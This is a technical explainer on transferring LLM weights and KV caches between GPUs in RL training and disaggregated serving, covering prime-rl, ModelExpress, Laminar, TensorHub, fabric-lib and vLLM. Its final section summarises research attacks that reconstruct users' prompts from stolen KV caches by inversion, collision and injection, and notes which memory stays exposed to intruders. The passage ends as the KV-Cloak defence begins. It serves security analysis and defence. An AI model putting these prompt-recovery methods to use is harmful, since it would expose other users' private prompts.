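Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes how inference workers in prime-rl calculate which bytes they need, read them from several trainers and assemble the pieces themselves. This leaves more work to the receiver than vLLM's engine does, where trainers reconstruct tensors and cut slices on request.

The trainers first publish a tensor table through ModelExpress, a service that passes transfer details between machines. The table gives each tensor's name, shape, number format and transfer group (the batch of tensors it will be sent with). For each part of a tensor, it also lists the trainer that holds it, its size and its registered GPU address.

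Prime Intellect adapted the recording method from an early version of vLLM's engine. Its recording object, LazyWeight, first passes through the code that converts prime-rl's tensor names and layouts into the Hugging Face format, and then through vLLM's loader, so the resulting plan covers both conversions.

The software divides each recorded list at the first operation that creates new data:

| Recorded operation | Effect | How prime-rl handles it |
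|---|---|---|
| Selecting, slicing, most transposing | Describes the same stored bytes differently | Converts it into addresses to read |
| Changing number format, quantizing, making a rearranged copy | Creates new data | Repeats it on the inference GPU after the read |
| Final copy into a parameter | Updates the live weights | Repeats it on the inference GPU |

This division works because a tensor is stored numbers plus a description of how to step through them. Slicing changes only the starting point and the shape. Transposing changes the stride, which is the distance in memory between neighbouring elements along each dimension. A worker can therefore apply these operations to memory on another machine by choosing which addresses to read.

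In Prime Intellect's example, a trainer holds experts 7 and 8 in one 2 × 4 × 8 tensor. In BF16 the tensor takes 128 bytes, so expert 7 occupies the first 64 and expert 8 the last 64. The worker that needs expert 8 skips the first 64 bytes and reads the rest. It then converts the numbers to FP8 and copies them into its live weights. When a slice spans several trainers' shards, the worker issues one read to each trainer, and the results go into adjacent parts of a single buffer.

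Both sides use staging arenas, which are blocks of GPU memory that the software registers at start-up and then reuses. For each group of tensors, the trainer fills its arena and sends the workers a notification with a version number. The workers then start the reads they prepared in advance. When the reads finish, the trainer gets a credit that lets it reuse that part of the arena. With at least two buffers, a worker can quantize one group while it reads the next.

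### The bandwidth lower bound

Before building the system, Prime Intellect calculated the shortest possible transfer time, much as the WeightBridge paper does. It assumed that each side divides the weights evenly among its ranks and that each rank has its own network card.

GLM-5.2 is about 1,600 GB in BF16. If the weights are split evenly over 64 trainer ranks, each rank sends 25 GB, which takes 0.5 seconds at 50 GB per second. If they are split evenly over 32 inference ranks, each rank receives 50 GB, which takes 1.0 second. The transfer therefore takes at least 1.0 second. Network cards with twice the bandwidth would halve that minimum, but more trainers would not reduce it.

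This calculation assumes one replica. With two replicas reading directly from the trainers, each trainer rank would send 50 GB, which still fits in 1.0 second. With three, each would send 75 GB, and the minimum time would rise to 1.5 seconds. The minimum in the WeightBridge paper doesn't grow this way because the receivers pass data on to one another.

### From 86.1 to 3.9 seconds

Prime Intellect tested GLM-5.2 on eight training machines and four inference machines, each with eight H200 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards. It timed the whole update, from the call that pauses generation to the one that resumes it, and took the median of 15 updates for each method:

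| Method | Median time (s) |
|---|---|
| NCCL broadcast from rank 0 | 86.1 |
| NIXL reads, with pause agreement every 32 generation steps | 9.3 |
| NIXL reads, with pause agreement at every generation step | 3.9 |

The first drop came from replacing the broadcast. The second had nothing to do with moving weights.

In this setup, every GPU runs its own requests through its own copy of the attention layers, while the experts are spread across all 32 GPUs. Each generation step therefore needs every GPU to take part. In *Native RL APIs in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues describe how this used to cause deadlocks when one GPU stopped for an update while another had already begun a step and was waiting for it. Their solution has two phases. A GPU that receives the pause command stops scheduling its own requests but still joins any step that others have started. Every 32 steps, all the GPUs compare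 their states, and they stop together if all have received the command.

On busy inference machines, waiting for that comparison could take 3 to 6 seconds. Prime Intellect made the GPUs compare at every step, which cut the median by 5.4 seconds. The extra comparisons may slow ordinary generation, and Prime Intellect is still measuring this effect with the vLLM team. It has shown that an update can take 3.9 seconds, but not yet that the change is a net gain for training.

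The remaining gap between 3.9 seconds and the 1.0-second minimum breaks down roughly as follows. The last two additions are calculated from Prime Intellect's figures:

| Component | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Ideal transfer of 50 GB to each inference rank | 1.0 |
| Extra data, about 2.2 times the ideal amount | +1.2 |
| Cards reaching about 45 GB per second, not 50 | +0.2 |
| Pausing, resuming and processing not hidden by the transfer | +1.5 |
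| Measured total | 3.9 |

The extra data has two causes. First, the calculation divides all the weights evenly, which is nearly right for experts but wrong for layers that every inference GPU holds in full. Second, some recorded lists create new data before slicing it, so the software has to divide the list before the slicing, and the worker fetches more than it will keep. Even a perfect network would therefore need about 2.2 seconds for this plan. Quantizing on the trainer would roughly halve the bytes but would tie the trainer to the inference engine's number format.

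### Is reading slower than writing?

Prime-rl's code is open, and *Faster RL Weight Transfers*, a blog post by jonahsamost, describes changing it from a pull to a push. Workers still recorded their loading plans, but they sent the resulting map to the trainers, which wrote the data into buffers on the inference GPUs. On two machines with eight H100s each, the update time fell from 6.7 to 2.4 seconds for Qwen3-32B and from 6.7 to 2.0 seconds for Qwen3-30B.

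These models are small enough that, with four replicas of two GPUs each and 50 GB per second per card, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.6 seconds for Qwen3-30B. Most of the pull's 6.7 seconds was therefore not spent transferring data. jonahsamost attributes the extra time to coordination. In the pull version he tested, the trainer announced each layer group through ModelExpress, the workers detected the announcement and started reading, and the trainer then had to detect that they had finished. In his push version, a notification arrived with the data over NIXL.

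He therefore changed both the transfer direction and the signal route, and the test can't separate their effects. Prime Intellect describes ready notifications that already travel over NIXL, so its published version may avoid part of the delay. The experiment shows that signalling for every group can add a lot of delay, but not that RDMA reads are inherently slow.

### Which trainer memory is open to reading?

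In both designs, the remotely readable memory is a staging buffer rather than the trainer's live shard:

| | vLLM with RDT | prime-rl |
|---|---|---|
| Open to remote reads | Buffer of packed slices | Staging arena |
| Contents | Slices cut for particular workers, mostly in BF16 | The trainer's own parts of the current tensor groups, mostly in BF16 |
| Registered | Once, at start-up | Once, at start-up |
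| Contents replaced | As the trainer packs new batches | After the workers finish reading a group |

These buffers hold only a small part of the model at any moment, but all the weights that the workers need pass through them during a full update. An intruder who could read every trainer's buffer quickly enough could collect the whole model in one update. The buffers remain registered between updates, and neither team describes clearing them, so the last data from one update may stay readable until the next begins.

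How long the registration lasts depends on how the software uses the library. By default, Ray registers a tensor when a program creates a reference to it for transfer, and withdraws the registration when the program no longer holds that reference. A program can instead keep the memory registered for the life of the process, which avoids repeating the slow registration step. vLLM registers its buffers once at start-up, which fits this second option. Prime Intellect says prime-rl also registers memory at start-up and does not withdraw the registration between updates.

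RDT does not require a staging buffer. In Ray's example of lasting registration, a trainer registers its weight matrix directly, which avoids a copy but leaves the whole live matrix open to reads for as long as the process runs. Ray also offers a registered memory pool and copies each tensor into it before a transfer, so only the copies in the pool are open to reads.

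## How do running replicas supply weights to new ones?

A new inference replica can copy its weights from a running replica of the same version and layout, since both need the same bytes. In the systems described so far, new weights come from trainers instead. Operators add replicas when demand rises or a machine fails, and a new replica cannot serve requests until its weights arrive. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly*, a post from December 2025, reports that loading the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 typically takes several minutes from a local disk and can take tens of minutes from remote storage.

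Copying weights from a running replica is faster than loading them from disk because the data moves between GPUs over RDMA. It is also simpler than a training update because the running replica has already split, merged and quantized its tensors, so a new replica with the same layout needs only an exact copy of each shard.

### Tensor R-Fork

SGLang's version of this is Tensor R-Fork, short for "remote fork". It pairs each GPU in the new replica with the GPU that holds the same shard in the running one. With the Mooncake Transfer Engine, the copy works as follows:

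1. When the source replica starts, the worker process for each GPU registers the memory that holds its live weights.
2. The new replica sends the source an HTTP request and gets back the addresses and remote keys.
3. Each new GPU reads its shard from its partner with one-sided reads, straight into its own weight memory.

The source GPU runs no extra code, so it keeps generating text during the copy. Mooncake can limit the rate of reads so that they don't saturate the source's network card. An operator has to turn this on with a start-up option on the source.

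R-Fork can also use NCCL. In that case the HTTP request asks the source to form a two-member group for each pair of GPUs, and each source GPU broadcasts its shard to its partner. LMSYS compares the two:

| | NCCL | Mooncake |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer | Both sides take part | New replica reads |
| Set-up time | Hundreds of milliseconds | Several seconds to register memory, which can overlap with other start-up work |
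| Effect on the source | Helps to form the groups, then runs GPU code that competes with generation | No GPU code |
| Extra software | None | Mooncake |

In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a much longer NCCL set-up time of 10 to 110 seconds on a GB300 NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs share an NVLink network. Group size may explain part of the difference, since one of their measurements, 11.9 seconds, is for a group of 20 processes. They also work for Scitix.AI, which has built a competing loader.

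That loader, FlashBoot, doesn't form groups. The source exports a 64-byte handle for its whole block of weights, and a GPU on another machine in the rack uses the handle to map that memory in about 10 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues report filling several replicas of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for R-Fork. The R-Fork figure is for its NCCL backend, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Mooncake backend, which doesn't form groups either.

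LMSYS reports that R-Fork cut the loading time for DeepSeek-R1 on eight H20 GPUs from several minutes to "mere seconds". This is plausible, since eight 400-gigabit network cards could carry the model's roughly 600 GB in 1.5 seconds. R-Fork also saves about 600 GB of local disk or host memory, because the new machine no longer needs a local copy to load from.

### Finding a source

In the basic version of R-Fork, an operator types the source's network address into the new replica's start-up command. This is impractical in a large cluster where replicas come and go, so LMSYS proposed a scheduler called the Planner. Each replica registers with the Planner after starting, reporting its model and how it has split the weights. The Planner also tracks each replica's health. A new replica requests a matching replica from the Planner and loads the weights from storage if there is none.

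vLLM's *RFork Guide* describes a working version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Each worker computes a seed key from three things: its configuration, the shapes and formats of its tensors, and the position of its shard. Two workers can share weights only if their keys match exactly. The key is also the credential for fetching a source's transfer details.

The planner gives each new worker a lease on a source, and sources send a heartbeat every 30 seconds by default to show that they are still available. In the guide's example planner, a source serves one reader at a time unless the operator raises the limit. So if ten replicas start together with only one source, one copies from it and the other nine load from storage. Once a replica has loaded, it can become a source itself, with some exceptions. For example, the software never advertises replicas that receive weight updates while running.

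### ModelExpress

NVIDIA's *ModelExpress*, a 2026 post, describes a similar system for clusters that run vLLM or SGLang. It is the same service through which prime-rl's trainers publish their tensor table. ModelExpress computes a source ID from the model and the runtime settings that determine the layout of its tensors, and a new replica considers only sources with the same ID. It tries four ways of loading, in this order:

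1. Reading from the GPU memory of a serving replica over RDMA, by default through NIXL.
2. Streaming the files from object storage or a local disk through a small buffer in host memory. Files from object storage never land on the local disk.
3. Reading files from local storage directly into GPU memory.
4. Using the inference engine's ordinary loader.

If one method is unavailable or fails before any weights have changed, ModelExpress tries the next. If a transfer fails partway, ModelExpress reinitializes the model before trying the next one, so that the replica never serves a mixture of old and new data.

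The first replica has to load from storage. After that, each replica that finishes loading becomes a source for others. If every source served one new replica at a time, the number of sources would double each round, and 15 new replicas would need four rounds. Adding sources speeds up loading because replicas reading from the same source share its outgoing bandwidth. When Zhu and colleagues had eight replicas read from one source on their NVLink rack, each got about 104 GB per second per GPU, compared with 825 GB per second for a single reader.

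NVIDIA tested ModelExpress with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has an 806 GiB checkpoint, on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. The weights and a set of compiled GPU programs moved from a serving replica to a new one in under 10 seconds. Total start-up time fell from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds. Part of that saving came from copying the compiled programs, since NVIDIA says that compiling and tuning them can take several minutes for a model like this. The rest of start-up still took over a minute and a half, so a faster transfer would save less than 10 seconds.

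During these copies, the ModelExpress service handles only metadata, and the weights go directly from one replica to the other. But the service can also store model files. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* documentation describes a mode in which workers without shared storage stream those files from the server over an ordinary network connection. The documentation recommends copying between replicas for large clusters and using a shared disk for small ones.

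ModelExpress divides a reinforcement learning update into four stages, much like those in prime-rl. Trainers publish a list of the shards they hold, and an inference worker finds the machines that have the version it needs, plans its reads, and pulls the data. NVIDIA says customers are still evaluating this feature, so Prime Intellect's 3.9-second update is better evidence of what the design can do.

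### Relay copies in host memory

A serving replica is a convenient source because its weights don't change. In reinforcement learning, the weights change every few minutes, and a worker may need the new version when the trainers are already computing the next one, so some machine has to keep a finished copy of that version.

Laminar, a training system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, keeps that copy of the weights in the inference machines' host memory, which is mostly idle. In *Laminar*, Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) rejected keeping it in GPU memory because it would leave less room for training batches on the trainers and for the KV cache on the inference workers.

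Each inference machine runs a relay worker, a separate process that holds the latest weights. After an update, the trainers send the new weights to one relay, the master, and go back to training. The master rearranges the weights into the layout the inference workers use, then passes them down a chain of relays over RDMA. When a replica finishes its current batch, it loads the new weights over PCI Express from the relay on its own machine.

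Sending a model through more than a hundred machines in turn sounds slow, but each relay starts forwarding the first chunk before it has received the rest. Sheng and colleagues calculate the total time as:

T = (p + k − 2) × (M·t / k + s)

Here p is the number of relays, including the master, and k is the number of chunks. M is the size of the model, t is the time to send one byte, and s is the fixed delay for starting each message. The first chunk makes p − 1 hops to reach the last relay, and the other k − 1 chunks arrive there one after another.

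A 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 GB in BF16. Sending it as a single chunk through 128 relays, each with a bandwidth of 400 GB per second and a start-up delay of 5 microseconds, would take 46 seconds. Splitting it into 3,000 chunks would cut that to 0.39 seconds, only slightly longer than the 0.36 seconds needed to copy the model between two machines. Sheng and colleagues measured just under 1.6 seconds for a model and cluster of this size, which is about four times the ideal but still short compared with the hundreds of seconds that an attempt can take.

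The trainers stalled for 0.64 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.40 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. These times don't depend on the number of replicas, because the trainers send only to the master. Inference workers waited up to 37% less on average than with an NCCL broadcast, and up to 47% less in the best case, when the new weights were already in the local relay. Laminar reached 5.48 times the training throughput of an existing system, partly because of the relays and partly because of a scheduler that lets each replica work at its own pace and moves slow attempts onto fewer machines.

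If an inference machine fails during a broadcast, Laminar can rebuild the chain in under a second. In one test, Laminar took about 252 seconds to allocate a replacement machine and start its replicas, while training continued.

*RLBoost* (2025), a system for training with cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time, keeps the source copies of the weights on the training machines instead of the inference replicas, so losing an inference machine doesn't remove a source copy. Each training machine copies the full model into its own host memory, and each inference replica pulls from one of these machines when it joins or when a new version is ready.

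### Reading from any replica during training

Laminar's relays put an extra copy of the model on every inference machine. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later ByteDance system, now in production, that normally needs no extra copies. Any trainer or inference replica that holds a given version of the weights can supply it to other replicas.

A central reference server tracks which replicas hold which versions but never stores weights. When a worker publishes a version, it gives the server a reference to the weights in its GPU memory and must then leave them unchanged. When another worker requests that version, the server directs it to the least busy replica, preferably in the same data centre. If the weights stay in the same buffers for a long time, the worker registers those buffers directly and others fetch the weights with one-sided reads. Once a worker has made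 its copy, other workers can fetch the weights from it too.

Before a replica overwrites its weights, it sends the server a request to unpublish them. The server stops sending new readers to that replica and waits for current ones to finish, so no reader gets partly overwritten weights. If the replica holds the last copy of a version that others may still need, it first saves the weights to host memory. Saving takes less than two seconds, and the system deletes the saved copy once another worker has that version or a newer version replaces it.

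TensorHub also lets workers read from a replica that is still loading. Each loading replica counts the tensors it has received, and other workers can copy those while the rest arrive. In a test with 50 GB on each GPU, the transfer took 2.2 seconds whether one or eight inference machines requested the weights at once. Without this feature, every machine read from the same trainer, and the total GPU time lost grew with the square of the number of machines.

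The largest test used a mock one-trillion-parameter model on 768 training GPUs and 256 separate inference GPUs:

| Method | GPUs that stall | Stall (s) | GPU-seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL | 1,024 | 5.3 | 5,400 |
| UCX, a point-to-point library | 1,024 | 4.0 | 4,100 |
| TensorHub | 256 | 3.1 (mean) | 790 |

The last column is the product of the other two. It nearly matches the 6.7-fold reduction over NCCL that Ye and colleagues report, and most of the gain comes from letting the trainers keep running. If all 1,024 GPUs had stalled for 3.1 seconds, the reduction would have been only 1.7-fold. Their NCCL baseline was also fast, taking about a tenth of the 53 seconds LMSYS measured for a broadcast of Kimi K2, a model of similar size.

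The saving is larger when the inference machines are in another data centre, connected by a slower link without RDMA. In ByteDance's older system, every replica fetched its own copy over that link, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds for a 9-billion-parameter model. With TensorHub, one replica fetched the weights over the link in 2.5 seconds, and the others copied the weights from that replica over RDMA in 0.45 seconds. TensorHub can also receive the first copy in host memory while the GPUs keep working, which cut the first replica's wait to 0.21 seconds.

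### How long the copies stay

These systems replace different stored copies, and keep their own for different lengths of time:

| System | Where the source copy sits | How long it stays | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor R-Fork | Live weights in a serving replica's GPU memory | Registered until the tensors are evicted or the process exits | The new machine's copy on disk or in host memory |
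| ModelExpress | Live weights in a serving replica's GPU memory | While the replica remains a source | Repeated loading from object storage or disk |
| Laminar | Host memory on every inference machine | Until a newer version arrives | A file system or database between trainers and workers |
| TensorHub | GPU memory of any replica with that version, or host memory for the last copy | Until the worker unpublishes it, or the system no longer needs the saved copy | A separate storage service with its own copies |

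None of these systems removes the need for a permanent checkpoint. R-Fork and ModelExpress still load the first replica from storage, and they fall back to storage when no source is available. Laminar restarts failed trainers from saved checkpoints. The systems mainly eliminate the copies that each new machine would otherwise have kept or downloaded.

In TensorHub, unpublishing a version removes it from the server's list, but withdrawing the memory registration is a separate step. In the example code from Ye and colleagues, an inference worker registers its buffers once, before it starts work, and reuses them for every version. With direct registration, a machine that kept the address and key could probably still read those buffers after the worker unpublished a version.

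Weights can also stay in memory while the inference engine restarts. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background process for SGLang that holds a GPU's weights so that the new engine can map the same memory instead of loading the files again. For the one-trillion-parameter Ling-2.6-1T, this cut weight loading from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds and total start-up from 8.8 minutes to about 32 seconds. For now, only engines on the same machine can use these weights, but LMSYS plans to let other machines in the cluster copy them too.

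## How do inference engines move KV caches between machines?

Once replicas have their weights and start serving, most of the traffic between prefill and decode machines is KV caches. A weight update moves the same tensors every time, so the software can plan the transfer once. A KV transfer happens for each request, its size depends on the prompt, and the memory it fills is soon reused for another user.

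### One request in fabric-lib

Perplexity's fabric-lib pushes KV caches with one-sided writes, as it does weights. Licker and colleagues call the two machines the prefiller and the decoder. A request goes through these steps:

1. A global scheduler picks a prefiller and a decoder, and forwards the request to the decoder.
2. The decoder allocates pages, which are fixed-size pieces of its KV cache memory. It sends the prefiller a message with the prompt's tokens, the address and remote keys of its cache, the numbers of the pages to fill, and an immediate value that will mark this request's writes.
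3. The prefiller runs the model. After each layer's attention step, its GPU increments a counter in memory. A processor thread polls the counter and posts writes for that layer's pages while the GPU carries on computing.
4. At the end, the prefiller writes a final block of extra data, such as the model's scores for the next token.
5. The decoder counts the writes as they arrive and starts decoding when it has them all.

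The decoder can calculate the total in advance because it receives one write per page per layer, plus one for the extra data. A 4,096-token prompt to Qwen3-235B fills 256 pages in each of the model's 94 layers, which makes about 24,000 writes. Counting writes is also more reliable than waiting for a final "finished" message, because Amazon's EFA network cards can deliver writes out of order, so the message could arrive before some of the data.

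The prefiller and decoder may split the cache differently across their GPUs. If each GPU holds different key-value heads, the prefiller uses offsets and strides to pick out the part that each decoder GPU needs. DeepSeek's models instead compress keys and values into one shared vector per token, and every GPU in a tensor-parallel group keeps a copy. In that case fabric-lib pairs prefiller and decoder GPUs at random, which spreads the load.

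### Why the prefiller has to confirm a cancellation

If a user closes a chat while the prompt is still in prefill, the decoder can't immediately give the chat's pages to another request. One-sided writes bypass the decoder's processor, so a write that the prefiller has already posted will still reach the decoder's memory. If the page belongs to another user's request by then, the write will corrupt that user's cache, and the model will compute part of their answer from the first user's prompt.

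The decoder therefore waits for the prefiller's confirmation before reusing the pages. The prefiller stops posting writes for the cancelled request, waits for the pending writes to finish, and then sends the confirmation.

A crashed prefiller cannot reply, so the two machines also exchange heartbeat messages. If the heartbeats stop, the decoder cancels the request after a timeout, assuming that writes from that prefiller can no longer reach it. This assumption is reasonable if the prefiller has crashed but less certain if its heartbeats are late, so the timeout must allow for delays.

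### How large is a cache?

In the Qwen3-235B test, each page holds 32 KiB and each group of 128 tokens takes eight pages per layer. This gives the size per token:

8 × 32 KiB ÷ 128 = 2 KiB per token per layer

2 KiB × 94 layers = 188 KiB per token

A prompt of 128K tokens (131,072) therefore produces about 25 GB. The eight pages match the model's four key-value heads, each of which needs one page for keys and one for values.

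Other models differ widely. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, give 320 KiB per token for Llama-3.1-70B, and Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, calculate 504 KiB for Llama-3.1-405B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SAC*, report 9.2 GB for a whole 128K-token request. The table puts all of these on the same basis, with the time that one 400-gigabit network card would need at full speed:

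| Model | KV cache per token | At 128K tokens | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 69 KiB | 9.2 GB | 0.18 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 KiB | 17 GB | 0.34 s |
| Qwen3-235B | 188 KiB | 25 GB | 0.50 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 320 KiB | 43 GB | 0.86 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 504 KiB | 68 GB | 1.35 s |

The cache's size depends more on the design of the attention layers than on the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than 80 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but its compressed cache is about half as large.

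### Does the transfer delay the first token?

Licker and colleagues measured time to first token for Qwen3-235B, first with prefill and decode on the same GPUs, then with the two stages on separate machines. Each stage used four H200 GPUs, each with 400 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth.

| Prompt (tokens) | Same GPUs (ms) | Separate machines (ms) | Difference (ms) | Compute per layer (ms) | Transfer per layer (ms) |
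|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 214 | 260 | 46 | 2.27 | 0.66 |
| 8K | 433 | 501 | 68 | 4.58 | 0.95 |
| 16K | 929 | 1,042 | 113 | 9.86 | 1.61 |
| 32K | 2,179 | 2,317 | 138 | 13.30 | 1.61 |
| 64K | 5,681 | 5,852 | 171 | 20.34 | 1.61 |
| 128K | 16,735 | 17,056 | 321 | 34.90 | 1.61 |

The transfer time stops growing at 16K tokens because the prefiller handles longer prompts in chunks of that size. Compute time keeps growing because each new chunk attends to all the earlier ones. For prompts of several chunks, the compute column appears to show only the last and slowest chunk, since multiplying that figure by the number of chunks would exceed the measured total.

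Separating the stages added 21% to the shortest prompt's time and 2% to the longest's. Licker and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their engine, which makes one extra decode pass for the last input token. The per-layer times support their view that the transfer is not the main cause. At 128K tokens, the transfers add up to about 1.2 seconds, but nearly all of that time overlaps with computation, because each transfer takes about a sixth of the time needed to compute a layer in the first chunk and less than a twentieth in the last.

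The extra pass probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. The difference grows from 46 to 321 milliseconds as the prompt gets longer, but a pass over a single token should slow down only slightly. At 128K tokens, that pass has to read the 25 GB cache, which four H200s can do in under 2 milliseconds, so something else must also take longer as the prompt grows.

These tests also use the easiest case for hiding a transfer, because the prefiller computes the entire prompt. Coding agents usually add a short tool result to a long conversation. In one trace that Yoon and Yu analysed, the median step had 66,700 tokens of context and only 1,100 new ones. A prefill machine that kept the earlier cache computes only the new tokens, but if the scheduler picks a decode machine without that context, the whole cache has to move.

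For the median turn of this kind, Yoon and Yu estimate a prefill time of 176 milliseconds for Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s. About 20 GB has to cross the network in that time, or 28.6 GB per second from each GPU. A full 400-gigabit link is fast enough. At half that bandwidth, which is common where operators spend less on the upper layers of the network, the transfer adds 67 milliseconds.

Transfers take much longer on slower cloud networks. *SmartGen* reports that with 25-gigabit links, moving the caches for 48,000 tokens took 6.5 times as long as the prefill. In that test, several prefill machines sent their caches to one decode machine, whose single link became the bottleneck.

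### Pulling after prefill

vLLM's main connector for KV transfers uses NIXL and normally works in the opposite direction. Lucchesi and Hu (2026), in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, describe four phases:

- Each worker registers its KV cache tensors with NIXL.
- It creates a descriptor for each block (vLLM's term for a page), giving its address, length and device.
- The first time a decode worker needs data from a particular prefill worker, the two exchange connection details and block layouts.
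- For each request, the scheduler tells the decode worker which blocks to fetch. The worker reads them over RDMA, then notifies the prefill worker that it can free them.

The read begins when prefill finishes, so the user waits for the entire transfer. The prefill machine computes a first token, but in the version AWS Neuron's *Tutorial* describes for Amazon's Trainium chips, the system discards that token and the decode machine generates all the output.

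How much this matters depends on the request. If every GPU used its full bandwidth, pulling 25 GB between two groups of four GPUs would take about 0.13 seconds, less than 1% of the 16.7-second prefill in the fabric-lib test. For the median agent turn above, the pull would take about 0.11 seconds after a 0.18-second prefill.

A pull avoids late writes into reused pages, but late reads can still be a problem. The prefill worker must keep the finished blocks until the decode worker has fetched them, which could take a while if the decode queue is long. According to vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide*, the prefill worker holds them on a 30-second lease by default, and heartbeats renew the lease while the request is waiting. If the lease expires, the prefill worker frees the blocks, and a decode worker that reads them afterward may get another request's data. vLLM logs an error after such a read,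 when it receives the completion notice for the expired request.

vLLM can also move caches back from decode to prefill. In a long chat, the decode machine already has the vectors for its own earlier answers, so the prefill machine can read them instead of computing them again. This needs a proxy that remembers where each conversation's blocks are. The decode machine keeps the blocks for eight minutes by default, and other machines can read them during that time.

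Hybrid models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H need a more complicated layout because they replace many attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of vectors for each token. In Lucchesi and Hu's example, the summary takes about 1 MB per layer. vLLM stores both kinds of data in the same memory, so it registers that memory once and creates two sets of descriptors for it.

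The choice of direction isn't permanent. vLLM also has a push connector, and AWS offers a write mode as well as a read mode.

### Pooled stores

Direct transfers serve one request at a time, but many requests start with the same text, such as a system prompt, a shared document or the earlier part of a conversation. A pooled store keeps the caches for these prefixes so that any server in the cluster can fetch them.

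Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot, streams each layer's cache to the decode machine during prefill, as fabric-lib does, and also keeps caches in a pool made from the servers' ordinary memory. According to Ma and colleagues, Mooncake and a similar system, LMCache, fill such a pool by first copying the cache from the GPU to a buffer in the server's own host memory, then sending it to the pool over RDMA. When a later request has the same prefix, the server handling it fetches the whole prefix cache before decoding.

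Reusing a KV cache can save a lot of computation. *SmartGen* cites hit rates of 60 to 90% for long-context workloads, so most of the prompt was already cached. But the network remains a bottleneck. Ma and colleagues found that fetches over a 100-gigabit link took tens of seconds when many long requests arrived together.

In the SAC paper's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 21% of a 128K-token cache while producing 1,000 tokens, because its attention layers select a few relevant tokens at each step. RDMA is too slow for fetching those tokens individually. SAC instead uses CXL, a newer type of link that lets a GPU read shared memory in small pieces as if it were local. The RDMA results deserve some caution because they come from the team that built SAC.

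The three designs leave different memory open to other machines:

| | fabric-lib | vLLM's NIXL connector | Pooled store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Prefiller writes during prefill | Decode worker reads after prefill | Servers save caches and later requests fetch them |
| Memory open to others | Decoder's KV cache, for writing | Prefill worker's KV cache, for reading | Memory pool, for saving and fetching |
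| How long the data stays | Until the request ends | Until the read or the end of the lease | Beyond the request, while the store keeps it |

An intruder would find the largest concentration of KV-cache data in the pool. SAC's test pool had 2 TB of memory, enough for the KV caches of more than 200 full-length DeepSeek-V3.2 contexts.

### Current use

Lin and colleagues list vLLM, SGLang, llm-d and NVIDIA's Dynamo as open-source platforms that separate prefill from decode. Dynamo and llm-d coordinate many copies of an engine across a cluster. SGLang's reference deployment of DeepSeek-V3 runs the two stages on 96 H100s. vLLM can also use Mooncake for direct transfers, but that integration has had serious vulnerabilities in its control channel.

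Schedulers affect how much data these systems move. Yoon and Yu report that Dynamo chooses a decode machine without considering which one already holds the conversation's cache. In llm-d tests with coding agents, about half of the cache on the decode side had come from prefill machines. Yoon and Yu also analysed one application in Alibaba's production service, where transfers typically took about 1.1 times as long as prefill.

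### What a stolen cache reveals

A KV cache contains no weights, but it can reveal the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates three ways to reconstruct prompts from caches, assuming the attacker has a copy of the cache and the weights of either the model that produced it or a closely related one.

**Inversion** reverses the calculation that produced a key. A layer computes each key by multiplying the token's input vector by a weight matrix and then rotating the result to encode the token's position. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker can undo both steps and recover the input vector. In the first layer, this vector identifies the token directly. The method fails in deeper layers, where the vector already mixes in information from other tokens, and on most recent models, whose key matrices are not square.

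In a **collision** attack, the attacker runs the model on possible next tokens and compares the resulting keys with the stolen ones. The correct token gives a much closer match than the others, so the attacker adds it to the prompt and moves to the next position. To save time, the attacker first tries the tokens with the highest predicted probability. On Llama-3.2-1B, searching only the top eighth of the vocabulary kept 96% of the accuracy and cut the average time from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds. The attack needs the cache from only one layer.

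**Injection** loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." It is simple and quick, but it needs the cache from every layer and often returns only the gist.

Luo and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 real chat prompts and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated text scores below about 0.1. In the calibrated version of the collision attack, the attacker can also submit known prompts and see their caches, which helps set the threshold for a match.

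| Attack | Exact weights | Base model's weights, fine-tuned target | Weights of a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, first layer | 1.00 on two models, 0.06–0.23 on three | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Collision | 0.45–0.92 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Calibrated collision | 0.98–1.00 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Injection | 0.42–0.77 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

With the exact weights, the calibrated attack recovered almost every prompt. Results were less consistent for the fine-tuned model, and weights from a different model were useless. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects its users' prompts to some extent. A thief who takes the weights can read any caches they have or later obtain.

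That protection doesn't apply to an intruder inside the service. A decode machine holds all or part of the weights, and with vLLM's NIXL connector it can read the prefill machines' caches. Someone who controls a full decode replica could in principle reconstruct prompts from requests that the replica never handled.

### Hiding the contents of the cache

Luo and colleagues propose a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block of the cache before it leaves the GPU:

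K′ = S P (K + A) M

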